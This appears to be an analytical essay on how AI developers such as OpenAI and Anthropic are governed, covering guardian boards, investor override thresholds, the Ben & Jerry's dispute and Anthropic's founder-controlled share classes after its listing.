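Now a bidder offers 110 for the whole company, intending to run it dirty. A stockholder with one share in a million cannot change the outcome, does not feel responsible for it, and sells. The bidder gains 10, and the stockholders have together brought about conduct that each of them would have voted against. Directors who want to keep their positions will foresee this and choose the dirty action before any bidder arrives. Hart and Zingales call this process amoral drift. ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, points out that it depends on stockholders judging a choice by its consequences. A stockholder who followed Kant's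 rule and asked what would happen if everyone sold would have a reason to refuse.

A founder who wants to prevent the drift can write the clean policy into the company's charter, keep shares with extra votes, or install a board like a charitable foundation's. Guardians whom investors cannot remove are a version of the last option, and they work well against a takeover because a bidder could buy every ordinary share and still not choose the board. Hart and Zingales themselves prefer to let stockholders vote on company policy, which relies on investors' consciences.

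*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that AI developers have designed their safeguards against the wrong people. OpenAI and Anthropic were then private companies without dispersed stockholders, and the pressure for profit came instead from "superstakeholders", the chapter's term for employees and technology suppliers who held shares and whom the company could not replace. A sale of employees' shares in early 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year before, so its staff had a great deal to lose when the nonprofit's board tried to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. The chapter says that its account of the employees' motives is partly speculation.

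It suggests giving staff more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if accidents occur, with an outside body such as Anthropic's trust as referee. But such shares typically vest after three years, and a researcher's work today might contribute to a disaster long after that. Another proposal is for the company to borrow money on terms that penalise it for abandoning its mission, and to pay staff and suppliers in cash instead of shares. Few lenders would offer enough money on those terms.

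The chapter shows that legal protection from stockholders is not enough, but that is not a good argument for handing control to investors. If staff and suppliers already push for profit, removing the guardians would leave nobody in the company with a duty to resist. Legal protection may also become more useful than it was in 2025, because OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and the original form of amoral drift begins with a company whose shares are widely held.

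### OpenAI's structure from 2019 to the restructuring

OpenAI has gone further than any other large developer in placing a charity above its business. When it created a for-profit arm with capped investor profits in 2019, the nonprofit's board continued to oversee the whole organisation. The for-profit arm's operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit, and OpenAI advised investors to regard their money "in the spirit of a donation". A coalition of former employees and advocacy groups wrote in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* that nonprofit control was meant to harness market forces without letting them overwhelm the charitable purpose.

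In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control. The nonprofit would have kept a minority of the shares and run charitable programmes in health, education and science, while a separate public benefit corporation ran the business. After the attorneys general of California and Delaware objected, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in charge and completed a different restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC.

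The change still narrowed the guardians' authority. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) describes the earlier arrangement as "management-level" control, under which the mission came before profit in every decision. The Foundation now chooses OpenAI Group's directors and can veto certain matters, but the mission comes first only on safety and security.

| Power | Who holds it | Main limit |
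|---|---|---|
| Appoint OpenAI Group's directors | The Foundation alone | Lasts as long as the Foundation keeps its special Class N shares |
| Remove those directors | The Foundation, or two-thirds of the stockholders' votes | Stockholders can remove at most a third of the board in twelve months |
| Halt a model's release | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | Covers safety and security, which OpenAI has not publicly defined |
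| Change the company's mission, sell the company or create new shares that elect directors | OpenAI Group, with the Foundation's written approval | The Foundation must warn California's attorney general before it consents to some of these |
| Prices, products, lobbying and other business | OpenAI Group's board and managers | The duty to balance profit, affected people and the mission |

### What the Safety and Security Committee can block

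The committee began with much less power. When OpenAI (2024) announced it that May, its role was to make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was a member. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* that Altman left the committee in September and that its powers grew.

OpenAI's safety committee now belongs to the OpenAI Foundation. According to the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the committee can require safeguards or stop a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. On questions of safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests. If the safety team asked for three more months of testing, the directors could not lawfully consider the revenue lost to the delay. This rule is much stronger than a public benefit corporation's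 ordinary duty to balance several interests.

The committee's power depends on what counts as a safety question. Its right of approval comes from a contract between the Foundation and the company, and a board resolution of September 2024 sets out its authority. OpenAI has published neither document. Not For Private Gain (2026) asks, for example, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The committee's authority clearly covers launches, but outsiders cannot tell where it ends, and whoever sets that limit can decide how much of the company the mission governs.

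### How far investors can reach

Investors have no vote on who sits on the Foundation's board. They can remove directors of OpenAI Group, but the two-thirds threshold makes this difficult. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the Foundation's stake at 26% when the restructuring closed, Microsoft's at roughly 27%, and that of employees and other investors at 47%. If the Foundation voted against a removal, its supporters would need about nine-tenths of the remaining shares, so Microsoft could block it by abstaining. Even if a removal succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

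New share issues could weaken this defence. If the Foundation's stake fell to 10%, its opponents would need about three-quarters of the other shares to remove a director. They still could not choose one, but repeated removals might make the remaining directors more careful about offending them.

The Foundation could also give up its position voluntarily. California's memorandum leaves its board free to relinquish the Class N shares, but it must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change that removes its right to appoint directors.

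### Who the guardians are

The Foundation's directors appear to choose one another. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) includes the nonprofit's bylaws at the time, which made the sitting directors its only members. They elected the board every year by majority vote and could remove a director with or without cause. The board has since grown beyond the seven seats those bylaws allowed, so OpenAI must have changed at least that clause.

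At the restructuring, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the board of OpenAI Group, the company they are supposed to supervise. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman.

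In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY, to its own board and OpenAI Group's. Nubank and BNY are both OpenAI customers. In September it appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, to its own board and the safety committee. He can attend OpenAI Group's board meetings but not vote. If no one else has left, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors serve on both boards.

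Besley and Ghatak's argument calls for a guardian who values the public good highly, and Christiano comes close. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. But he has only one of eleven votes. The other directors have duties to the mission when they act for the Foundation, but when they act for the company on matters other than safety, they must balance several interests, including profit. *Not For Private Gain* warns that if most of them are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors means very little.

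Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the Foundation also has money at stake. Its shares were worth about $130 billion at the restructuring and close to $200 billion by September 2026. The Foundation can therefore pay for safety research, much as the charity pays the government to improve the school. But a delay that took 1% off the company's value would cost the Foundation about $2 billion. It will also receive more shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. Not For Private Gain argues that this promise may lead the Foundation to favour speed when caution would benefit the public.

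These guardians may not use their power. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory", because nothing showed that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The attempt to dismiss Altman is evidence against his claim, although it failed. Kolter gave further evidence in May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested two model delays, that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that it had met no resistance. He did not say how long the delays were or what they cost, so his testimony shows that the committee can slow a launch but not that it would do so at great expense.

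The committee's members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had any staff to help them oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If the committee relies on the company's managers for test results and analysis, it will have less power in practice than its formal authority suggests.

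### Evidence from companies that foundations own

Nonprofit control of a large business is rare in the United States but common in northern Europe. For example, Danish foundations control the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. These companies offer the longest record of what happens when outside investors cannot take over the board.

*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen et al., 2018) compares Danish foundation-owned companies with companies under other kinds of ownership. The foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. Earlier studies had found them about as profitable as other companies on average, which is surprising if one expects managers to become lazy when no investor can remove them.

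Hansmann and Thomsen looked for the reason by comparing 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. Companies performed better financially when the foundation's board was more separate from the company's management. Hansmann and Thomsen argue that this distance helps a foundation's directors act as "virtual owners" who judge the business objectively. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* doubts that Anthropic's trustees will come to see themselves this way, since they serve one-year terms and two had left without being replaced when the paper was written. OpenAI's guardians, by contrast, lack distance from the business, because nine of the eleven help to direct it.

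These studies are evidence against one common worry, that a company without investor control will waste money and fail. They are much weaker evidence about safety, because a foundation-owned company could survive and make a profit while imposing risks on the public. The comparison with other companies may also exaggerate what foundations achieve, because a founder is more likely to leave a healthy company to a foundation than a failing one.

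AI developers also need far more outside money than most brewers do. A developer that must raise billions of dollars every year has to keep persuading new investors to accept the guardians, while a company that borrows little and grows from its own profits can disappoint investors and still fund itself. The Danish record provides little evidence of how long an AI developer's investors would keep accepting the guardians.

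### Who holds the guardians to account

If investors cannot remove the guardians, who can? Directors who elect one another may become careless, serve their friends or pursue an eccentric idea of the mission. Guardians with no financial stake may lose nothing when they make a bad decision, whereas investors lose money. A broader mission also makes it harder to show that a guardian has betrayed it.

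Defenders of OpenAI's structure reply that its guardians are accountable. The Foundation's directors owe legal duties to its mission, and the attorney general can enforce them in court. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), state law makes the attorney general the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity". Not For Private Gain believes that an attorney general could in principle intervene if the safety committee failed to stop a dangerous release for commercial reasons. Defenders can add that the arrangement is meant to keep guardians independent of investors, because a guardian whom investors could dismiss for ordering an expensive delay would have a strong reason not to order one.

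The reply is stronger for OpenAI than for Anthropic, because Anthropic's trust is not a charity and so has no state official to represent the public. Anthropic's legal advisers have said that the company and sufficiently large, long-standing groups of stockholders may sue to enforce the trust's terms. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that stockholders might sue trustees whose caution harmed the company, but would have little reason to sue trustees who allowed a profitable and unsafe launch. At OpenAI, the attorney general at least has the authority to object if the directors are too lax, but would have to learn about the launch in time and be willing to challenge directors who know far more about the model.

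## The case for letting investors remove the guardians

Investors watch a company more closely than an attorney general can, and they lose money when its guardians make a bad decision. An investor override would use that attention by letting a large majority of stockholders remove the guardians or change their powers. Two legal scholars at Harvard make the fullest argument for an override, drawing much of their evidence from an ice-cream company.

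### Guardians who do too much

Critics of guardians usually expect them to do too little, giving way because the company needs new capital and its founders and staff own shares. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) accept that this can happen but argue that guardians may also do too much, costing investors a great deal and still achieving the opposite of their mission. The paper calls this outcome "double trouble".

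A company can tie a manager's pay to profit, but it cannot write a similar bonus for benefiting humanity because nobody can measure that result well enough. Guardians who choose their own successors also have nobody above them to dismiss them. Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals", meaning people who act for others but answer to no one. They may be wise, but they may also pursue a personal cause or overestimate their power, and investors would bear the consequences.

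Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They exclude Hershey and Novo Nordisk because the bodies that control those companies want them to make money. The Hershey Trust, for example, uses the chocolate company's profits to support a school. This distinction further weakens the Danish evidence for guardians. A foundation that needs dividends for medical research has little reason to fight the other stockholders, so its success is weak evidence of how a foundation would fare if its mission might require it to turn down revenue.

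### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and ran it for social causes as well as profit. By 1999 its stock had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, and in 2000 the consumer-goods company Unilever bought it. To win the deal, Unilever agreed to divide control. Unilever would appoint the chief executive and run finance and operations, and a separate board would protect the social mission and the integrity of the brand. That board could stop the chief executive from licensing the brand in ways it reasonably considered inconsistent with that integrity. Unilever filled two of the board's eleven seats. The other nine directors elected their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could remove one of them.

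For twenty years the two sides mostly kept their disputes private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Vermont. The board objected, and it says Unilever then dropped the plan.

The board and Unilever broke publicly over Israel. Avi Zinger, a businessman, had made and sold the ice cream there under licence since the late 1980s, including in territory beyond Israel's 1967 borders. In July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements in that territory. Israeli law bars companies from refusing sales based on location, so Zinger could not easily comply while selling in the rest of the country. On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. Against the board's wishes, the chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, included a sentence saying the brand would stay in Israel "through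 a different arrangement". The board publicly disowned that sentence.

Unilever bore most of the consequences. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell its securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of its stock. Zinger sued, as did some of Unilever's investors, and Israel's competition authority opened an investigation. Unilever's stock very quickly lost almost $10 billion in value. Nelson Peltz, an activist investor who had urged Unilever's chief executive to end the boycott, joined the company's board in July 2022. The chief executive announced his retirement that September.

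In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the disputed territory under Hebrew and Arabic versions of the name. As a result of the board's attempt to end the sales, Zinger went from licensee to owner. The board then sued Unilever, and the two sides settled that December. Unilever promised $5 million for humanitarian and human rights groups, which the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would select with Unilever's consent. The two sides soon disagreed over which groups should get the money, and the board sued again in November 2024.

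Unilever completed the spin-off of its ice-cream brands in December 2025, creating The Magnum Ice Cream Company. The new company set a nine-year limit on directors' terms, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the new parent's code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court for permission to challenge both changes.

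### How much one ice-cream company can show

Fried and Reiter, who disclose that Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration related to one of these disputes, treat the case as a failure for both investors and guardians. The financial part of that judgment is uncertain because the boycott may not have caused the whole $10 billion fall. Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time, and a news report that the paper cites for the fall links it to rising commodity prices. Another cited report connects the chief executive's departure with a failed attempt to buy part of the drug maker GSK. The lawsuits and the pension funds' sales clearly resulted from the boycott, but the paper does not estimate their cost separately.

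Another explanation for the guardians' defeat is that they could refuse to renew a licence but could not stop Unilever from giving Zinger the business. Fried and Reiter themselves suggest that the directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power. OpenAI's guardians choose the directors of the whole company, so they are better placed to carry out their decisions. Ben & Jerry's may therefore be as much a warning about splitting control between two hostile parties as about guardians whom nobody can remove. The new parent company also displaced the guardians without an explicit override, although a court may yet reverse this.

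The case better supports the narrower claim that a mission can drift far from what the parties had in mind. The 2000 agreement listed priorities such as sustainable farming and opposition to a growth hormone used in dairy cows, and the company's articles called its mission "nonpartisan". Fried and Reiter argue that the boycott fitted neither the listed priorities nor a nonpartisan mission, though the directors believed their duty to the mission required it. Unilever could hardly have foreseen this dispute two decades earlier. An AI developer's duty to benefit humanity is even more open-ended, and its future guardians will be people today's investors have never met.

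The paper counts OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 as a second case of double trouble. Two failures among three companies is striking, but the sample is too small to estimate a failure rate. Ben & Jerry's also operated for two decades before its arrangement broke down.

The public also has much more to lose from weak guardians at an AI developer than at an ice-cream company, where overzealous guardians can hurt the owner but weak ones cannot cause a catastrophe. Fried and Reiter say they do not know whether OpenAI's fully protected guardians are good for society, and they accept that an override substantially reduces guardians' power to protect it. Their argument is therefore most convincing as advice to investors. It supports an override as public policy only if investors would remove guardians for foolish decisions but not when the danger was real.

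### When control should change hands

Aghion and Bolton's *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (1992) explains why neither the entrepreneur nor the investor should always be in charge. In their model, an entrepreneur with an idea but no money raises funds from an investor who cares only about financial returns. The entrepreneur also values things that bring in no cash, such as running the company. After the investment, someone will have to make a decision that the contract could not describe in advance. But the contract can make control depend on a public signal of how the company is doing, such as its earnings.

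In an invented example, an investor must put in $115 million, and the company is equally likely to do well or badly. The decision is whether to keep the company going or sell it. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| Company's condition | Cash if it keeps going | Founder's private benefit if it keeps going | Cash if sold | Better choice overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 140 | 40 | 150 | Keep going (180 against 150) |
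| Bad | 40 | 30 | 90 | Sell (90 against 70) |

Suppose the founder always decides. She prefers to keep going, so when the company does badly, the investor must pay her at least 30 to agree to a sale. That leaves him with 60 at most. Since he would receive 140 in the good case, he can expect no more than 100 on average, and he refuses to invest.

If the investor always decides, he will invest, but he will sell a healthy company. The sale brings in only 10 more than keeping it going, and the founder loses a benefit worth 40. She would pay him not to sell, but she has no savings. He needs about 96% of the shares to recover his investment, and her remaining 4% is worth too little to make up for what he would lose by not selling.

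Contingent control solves both problems. The founder keeps control if the company does well, and the investor takes control if it does badly. If the investor takes all the cash, he receives 140 or 90, an average of 115, which is just enough to persuade him to invest. The decisions each would make are also best for the two of them together.

At an AI developer, public safety is much like the founder's private benefit. Those who value it cannot easily pay investors to protect it, and guardians who always decide may deter investors. Fortune (2026) quotes Fried's prediction that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price, OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify their agreement. Letting investors override the guardians could make guardians more acceptable to them, though this is not always necessary. Microsoft committed up to $13 billion to OpenAI when investors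 had no legal power to remove the nonprofit's directors.

### What venture capitalists write into contracts

*Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (2003), by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg, compared this theory with 213 investments that 14 venture capital firms made in 119 young companies. The contracts dealt separately with votes, board seats and shares of the profit, and often made them depend on performance. Usually, much as Aghion and Bolton had described, investors took full control if the company did badly, and gave up most of their control but kept their share of the profits if it did very well.

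Investors held a majority of the votes in roughly half of the financings if the founders met all their targets, and in nearly 70% if they missed them. Voting control therefore depended on performance in about one financing in six. In about six cases out of ten, neither the founders nor the investors had a majority on the board, so outside directors often held the deciding votes.

These contracts show that investors will accept limits on their control and that contingent control can work in practice. But their triggers mostly track the company's progress, such as its earnings, and are a poor measure of danger to other people. An AI developer that is falling behind its rivals may be short of money and tempted to cut its safety tests. A standard venture capital contract could then hand control to investors just when the public most needed guardians. A better trigger would respond to the danger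 itself, but danger is much harder to verify than earnings.

### Anthropic's trust before the stock market listing

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) used contingent control differently, shifting control towards the guardians as the company grew. Anthropic included an early version, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, in its first investment documents in 2021 and spent two years revising it with outside lawyers. In 2023 the company created Class T stock, which only the trust could hold.

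At first this stock elected one of five directors. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post from the website AI Lab Watch, dates the second seat to July 2024 and the third, which gave the trust the right to elect a majority, to November 2024. Each step depended on either a date or the amount of money raised. The final step would have happened by May 2027 at the latest, but Anthropic passed $6 billion raised before then. The board later expanded to seven seats, and the trust could elect four.

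Anthropic explained the delay by saying that a young company works better with few people to consult, and that its effects on the public grow as it matures. Money raised and calendar dates are easy to verify, so this part of the design avoided the problem of defining danger. It also gave the guardians the least power when investors had put in the least money, and more power as the company's models became more capable.

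Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. The trustees served one-year terms and elected their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. According to an account on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who designed the trust, trustees could request any information reasonably suited to their purpose. The company could withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential information. The trustees got only five days' notice of major transactions, such as a transfer of shares carrying at least half of the votes, and could stop one mainly through the directors they had elected.

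Those directors did not fully control the board. Fried and Reiter point out that the certificate could then require 61% of the board for some matters unless the preferred stockholders' director agreed, and four directors out of seven fall short of that. Three out of five, at 60%, would also have been too few. Anthropic later removed this rule from the certificate, though loops thinks the private agreement with investors probably still gave their director some powers. In early October 2026, one of the trust's four seats was also vacant, so the board had three trust directors and three others. The chief executive had the casting vote in a tie.

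### The vote that could change the trust

Stockholders had a more direct way to limit the trustees. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that "sufficiently large supermajorities" of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but it did not say how large. *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* takes the 85% figure from a copy of the certificate obtained from the state of Delaware. The certificate gave stockholders two ways to approve a change to the trust's rights.

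| Method | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All voting shares together | 75% of the votes | 85% of the votes |
| Separate votes by group | A majority of the founders' voting shares, of the Series A shares and of the other voting preferred shares | 75% of the founders' voting shares, 50% of the Series A shares and 75% of the other voting preferred shares |

Anthropic sold the Series A shares in its first large funding round. The trust's own shares did not count towards either total.

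These thresholds did not amount to a complete override, because changing the trust's rights in the certificate also required the approval of 75% of the board. On a board of five, that meant four directors, including at least two whom the trust had elected. On a board of seven, it meant six, including at least three of the four the trust had elected.

Any power to bypass the trustees and their directors was therefore probably in the private trust agreement, as loops also presumed after finding no override in the latest certificate. Stockholders could presumably have amended the agreement to replace the trustees, and the new trustees could then have replaced the directors.

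The lawyers' account for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance describes a single set of amendment procedures for the trust agreement, the certificate and the related contracts, which suggests that the 85% threshold also applied to the trust agreement. But outsiders could not check this until Anthropic began publishing its governance papers in October 2026. They also could not read the investors' rights agreement or the voting agreement that defined who counted as a founder. As late as May 2026, Fried and Reiter described the majority needed to change the trust as "unspecified". Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) still called the trust opaque four days before Anthropic filed its registration statement.

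### Whether the override made the trust weak

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an earlier AI Lab Watch post, argues that Anthropic was claiming credit for an arrangement whose strength outsiders could not judge. The company had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. If trustees know that stockholders can remove them, they may avoid an expensive decision even if nobody threatens them. This power could therefore weaken the trust without ever being used, and outsiders would see no sign of it.

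The trust's designers reply that a new institution may contain mistakes, which a permanent arrangement would preserve. They made the trust easier to change in its early years and harder to change later, as experience accumulated and the technology became more powerful. The certificate supports this account, since the later, higher threshold reduced the share of votes needed to block a change from just over 25% to just over 15%. Even so, the lower threshold remained in force for a full year after the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board.

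A later update to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* softened the criticism, tentatively calling the thresholds very reasonable, but still asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement or let an independent person read it.

Fried and Reiter expect stockholders to use the override mainly against unreasonable guardians. They argue that a very large majority would be unlikely to oppose guardians strongly when humanity was truly at risk, and that stockholders who did might still fear public criticism or government action. The worked example from incomplete-contract theory gives a reason to doubt this. In the example, investors gain billions from a release whether the hazard is mild or grave. If they cared only about money, they would want to remove guardians who ordered a delay, even when the hazard is grave and a delay is clearly best for society.

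A high threshold helps only if some investors have concerns beyond their shared financial interest, such as conscience, fear for their own safety, or ownership of other companies that a disaster would damage. A rule requiring 85% of investors to agree before removing the guardians lets a fairly small group of such people protect them. A 51% rule would give much less protection and come close to ordinary investor control.

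At Anthropic, the most likely members of that small group were the founders. Fried and Reiter estimate that each of the seven co-founders owned slightly less than 2% of the company in early 2026, or about 13% in total. Some shares had no vote. A comment on *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* cites a report that these included the Series B shares, many of which the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX had bought. If a fifth of all shares had no vote and all the founders' shares had one, the founders would have held about 16% of the votes, enough to block the 85% route. The other route required approval from 75% of the founders' own voting shares. On those assumptions, outside investors could not have changed the trust without some founders' support. Under the registration statement that Anthropic filed in October 2026, the founders would receive even more votes just before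 the share sale was completed.

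## The case for control by founders and staff

Before Anthropic sold shares to the public, its seven co-founders owned about an eighth of the company, which was probably enough to stop outside investors from changing the trust. In November 2026 Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 each for a stock market listing on the 19th, and the co-founders now hold 50.1% of the general stockholder vote. The case for giving founders this much power depends on what they know, what they originally intended, and whether they can say no to investors and poorly informed outsiders, rather than on how much of the company they own.

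### Idiosyncratic vision

Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani argue in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016) that many founders want control so that they can carry out a plan they believe will earn more than the market return, but whose value they cannot prove to anyone else. They call the value a founder places on such a plan "idiosyncratic vision." Other legal scholars often assume that a founder who insists on control wants to take something from the other stockholders, such as an inflated salary.

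Supporters of founder control cite Henry Ford. Investors in his early companies wanted a car to sell, while he wanted to keep improving the design. He left one of those companies in 1902, and its investors turned it into Cadillac. He later won control of the Ford Motor Company and used it to build cheap cars for a mass market.

Suppose a founder thinks another year of work will raise a company's value from $100 million to $200 million, but the investors expect it to fall to $80 million. Investors with control will stop the work, even if everyone is honest. If the founder has control and turns out to be right, an investor with 40% of the shares gains $40 million. Goshen and Hamdani would therefore leave business strategy to the founder and have courts police deals in which the founder takes more than a fair share.

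A three-month delay at an AI developer could be this kind of plan. Researchers may see something worrying in a model's behaviour but be unable to convince an outsider that the danger is real. Anthropic's co-founders include Christopher Olah, a pioneer of research into what happens inside AI models. Its trustees are a global health leader, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, a national security expert and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

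Founders also know what they meant by their commitments. A court can do little with the phrase "responsible development", but the people who chose it can ask what they were trying to prevent. Anthropic's registration statement calls its co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that chief executive Dario Amodei claimed at the listing that an obsession with safety had been part of the company from the start.

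Founders with a majority of the votes can also refuse a takeover. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors could not lawfully have rejected Elon Musk's offer merely because they distrusted him, since the offer was far above their advisers' valuation. A public benefit corporation's directors have more freedom to refuse, but founders with 50.1% of the votes can defeat a merger themselves, whatever the price.

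Much of this reasoning also applies to safety staff, whose work no contract can fully specify. They may also know when managers have cut a test short, while a trustee would have to rely on someone to report it.

### What the theory assumes about founders' motives

In Goshen and Hamdani's account, a founder wants to make the company more valuable and shares the gain with investors. If the founder's plan fails, both lose money. This gives investors some protection against the founder's mistakes, but it does little for strangers whom an unsafe model might harm.

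A costly delay also fits the theory only if the founder expects safety to be profitable eventually. But some delays will protect the public without ever recovering their cost. Under the theory, investors have no reason to accept those delays, and the public has no assurance that founders would choose them.

The founders' vision may be dangerous. In Mowshowitz's reading of the registration statement, the core of Anthropic's business plan is AI that helps to build better AI, which the company considers necessary to keep up with its rivals. Founders who sincerely believed this was necessary could use their control to speed up work that cautious outsiders wanted to slow down. Founder control therefore protects the public only if the founders are sincere, judge the danger well, and care about people who own no shares.

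### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Since the listing, Anthropic has had five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and other ordinary stockholders | General matters, with one vote per share and 49.9% of the total vote | An equal claim per share |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters, including some disputes over one of the trust's directors | None |
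| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which holds the only share | General matters, with 50.1% of the total vote | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | The same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | The election and removal of four of the seven directors | None |

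The structure leaves some of the largest owners without a general vote. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%. Seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought $26 billion of Class N shares alongside the public offering. Suppliers can still have influence through their contracts. A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Such sales create more voters but do not weaken the founders, because Class A shares together can never carry more than 49.9% of the vote.

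### How the founders vote

The Class F share belongs to Founder LLC. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the company's members as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann is not a member, although Anthropic still considers it fair to call him a co-founder, according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026).

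A majority of the continuing members decides how to vote the share. With all seven in place, any four can elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose and settle most other matters that go to stockholders. Those four would own less than 6% of the company. If no majority agrees, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so a deadlock among the founders would give ordinary stockholders real power over that vote.

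Founders also run the company day to day. Dario Amodei is chief executive, and his sister Daniela is president and chairs the board. According to Popular AI, the registration statement denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit mandate for executives to defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model. In practice, a launch decision will usually start with a founder and will stay with that founder unless directors step in.

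### When the founders' control ends

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in Founder LLC for 90 days. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that the founders may also choose to end their control ten years after the listing. Neither account mentions a requirement that they do so.

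This is a form of contingent control, and anyone can verify the event that triggers it. It also partly answers an objection about OpenAI from Jesse Fried, one of the scholars who studied Ben & Jerry's. He told Fortune that a governance arrangement has to work for decades, under successors who may be less congenial than today's leaders. At Anthropic, the special vote expires as the original founders leave, so investors don't have to trust successors they have never met.

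Power could become very concentrated before then. Lichtenberg notes that a co-founder can give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over the Class F vote. If only three founders remained and each had done this, two of them could cast 50.1% of the votes while owning about 0.05% of the company.

Once the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so two or three of its seven seats would come up for election each year. Companies once used such staggered boards to deter hostile takeovers, because a bidder who won every election would need at least two annual meetings to replace most of the board. At Anthropic, even that bidder would lack a majority, since the trust would keep its four seats. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left.

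### A dispute over one director

While the founders remain, the trust's majority is less secure than it looks. Suppose the board votes on delaying a launch for three months. Three of the trust's four directors support the delay, but the fourth joins the three directors elected by the founders' vote in opposing it, so it fails by four votes to three. The trustees don't accuse the fourth director of misconduct, but they no longer trust that director's judgment and decide on removal.

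1. The answer depends first on which seat the director holds. One of the trust's four seats is a "designated" seat with an extra safeguard. The trust can remove the directors in its other three seats without anyone's approval.
2. If the director holds the designated seat, the trust asks the board's nominating committee to approve the removal. If the committee agrees, the director leaves.
3. If the committee objects, it can send the decision to the employees, who vote through their Class E shares. The co-founders hold none of these shares.
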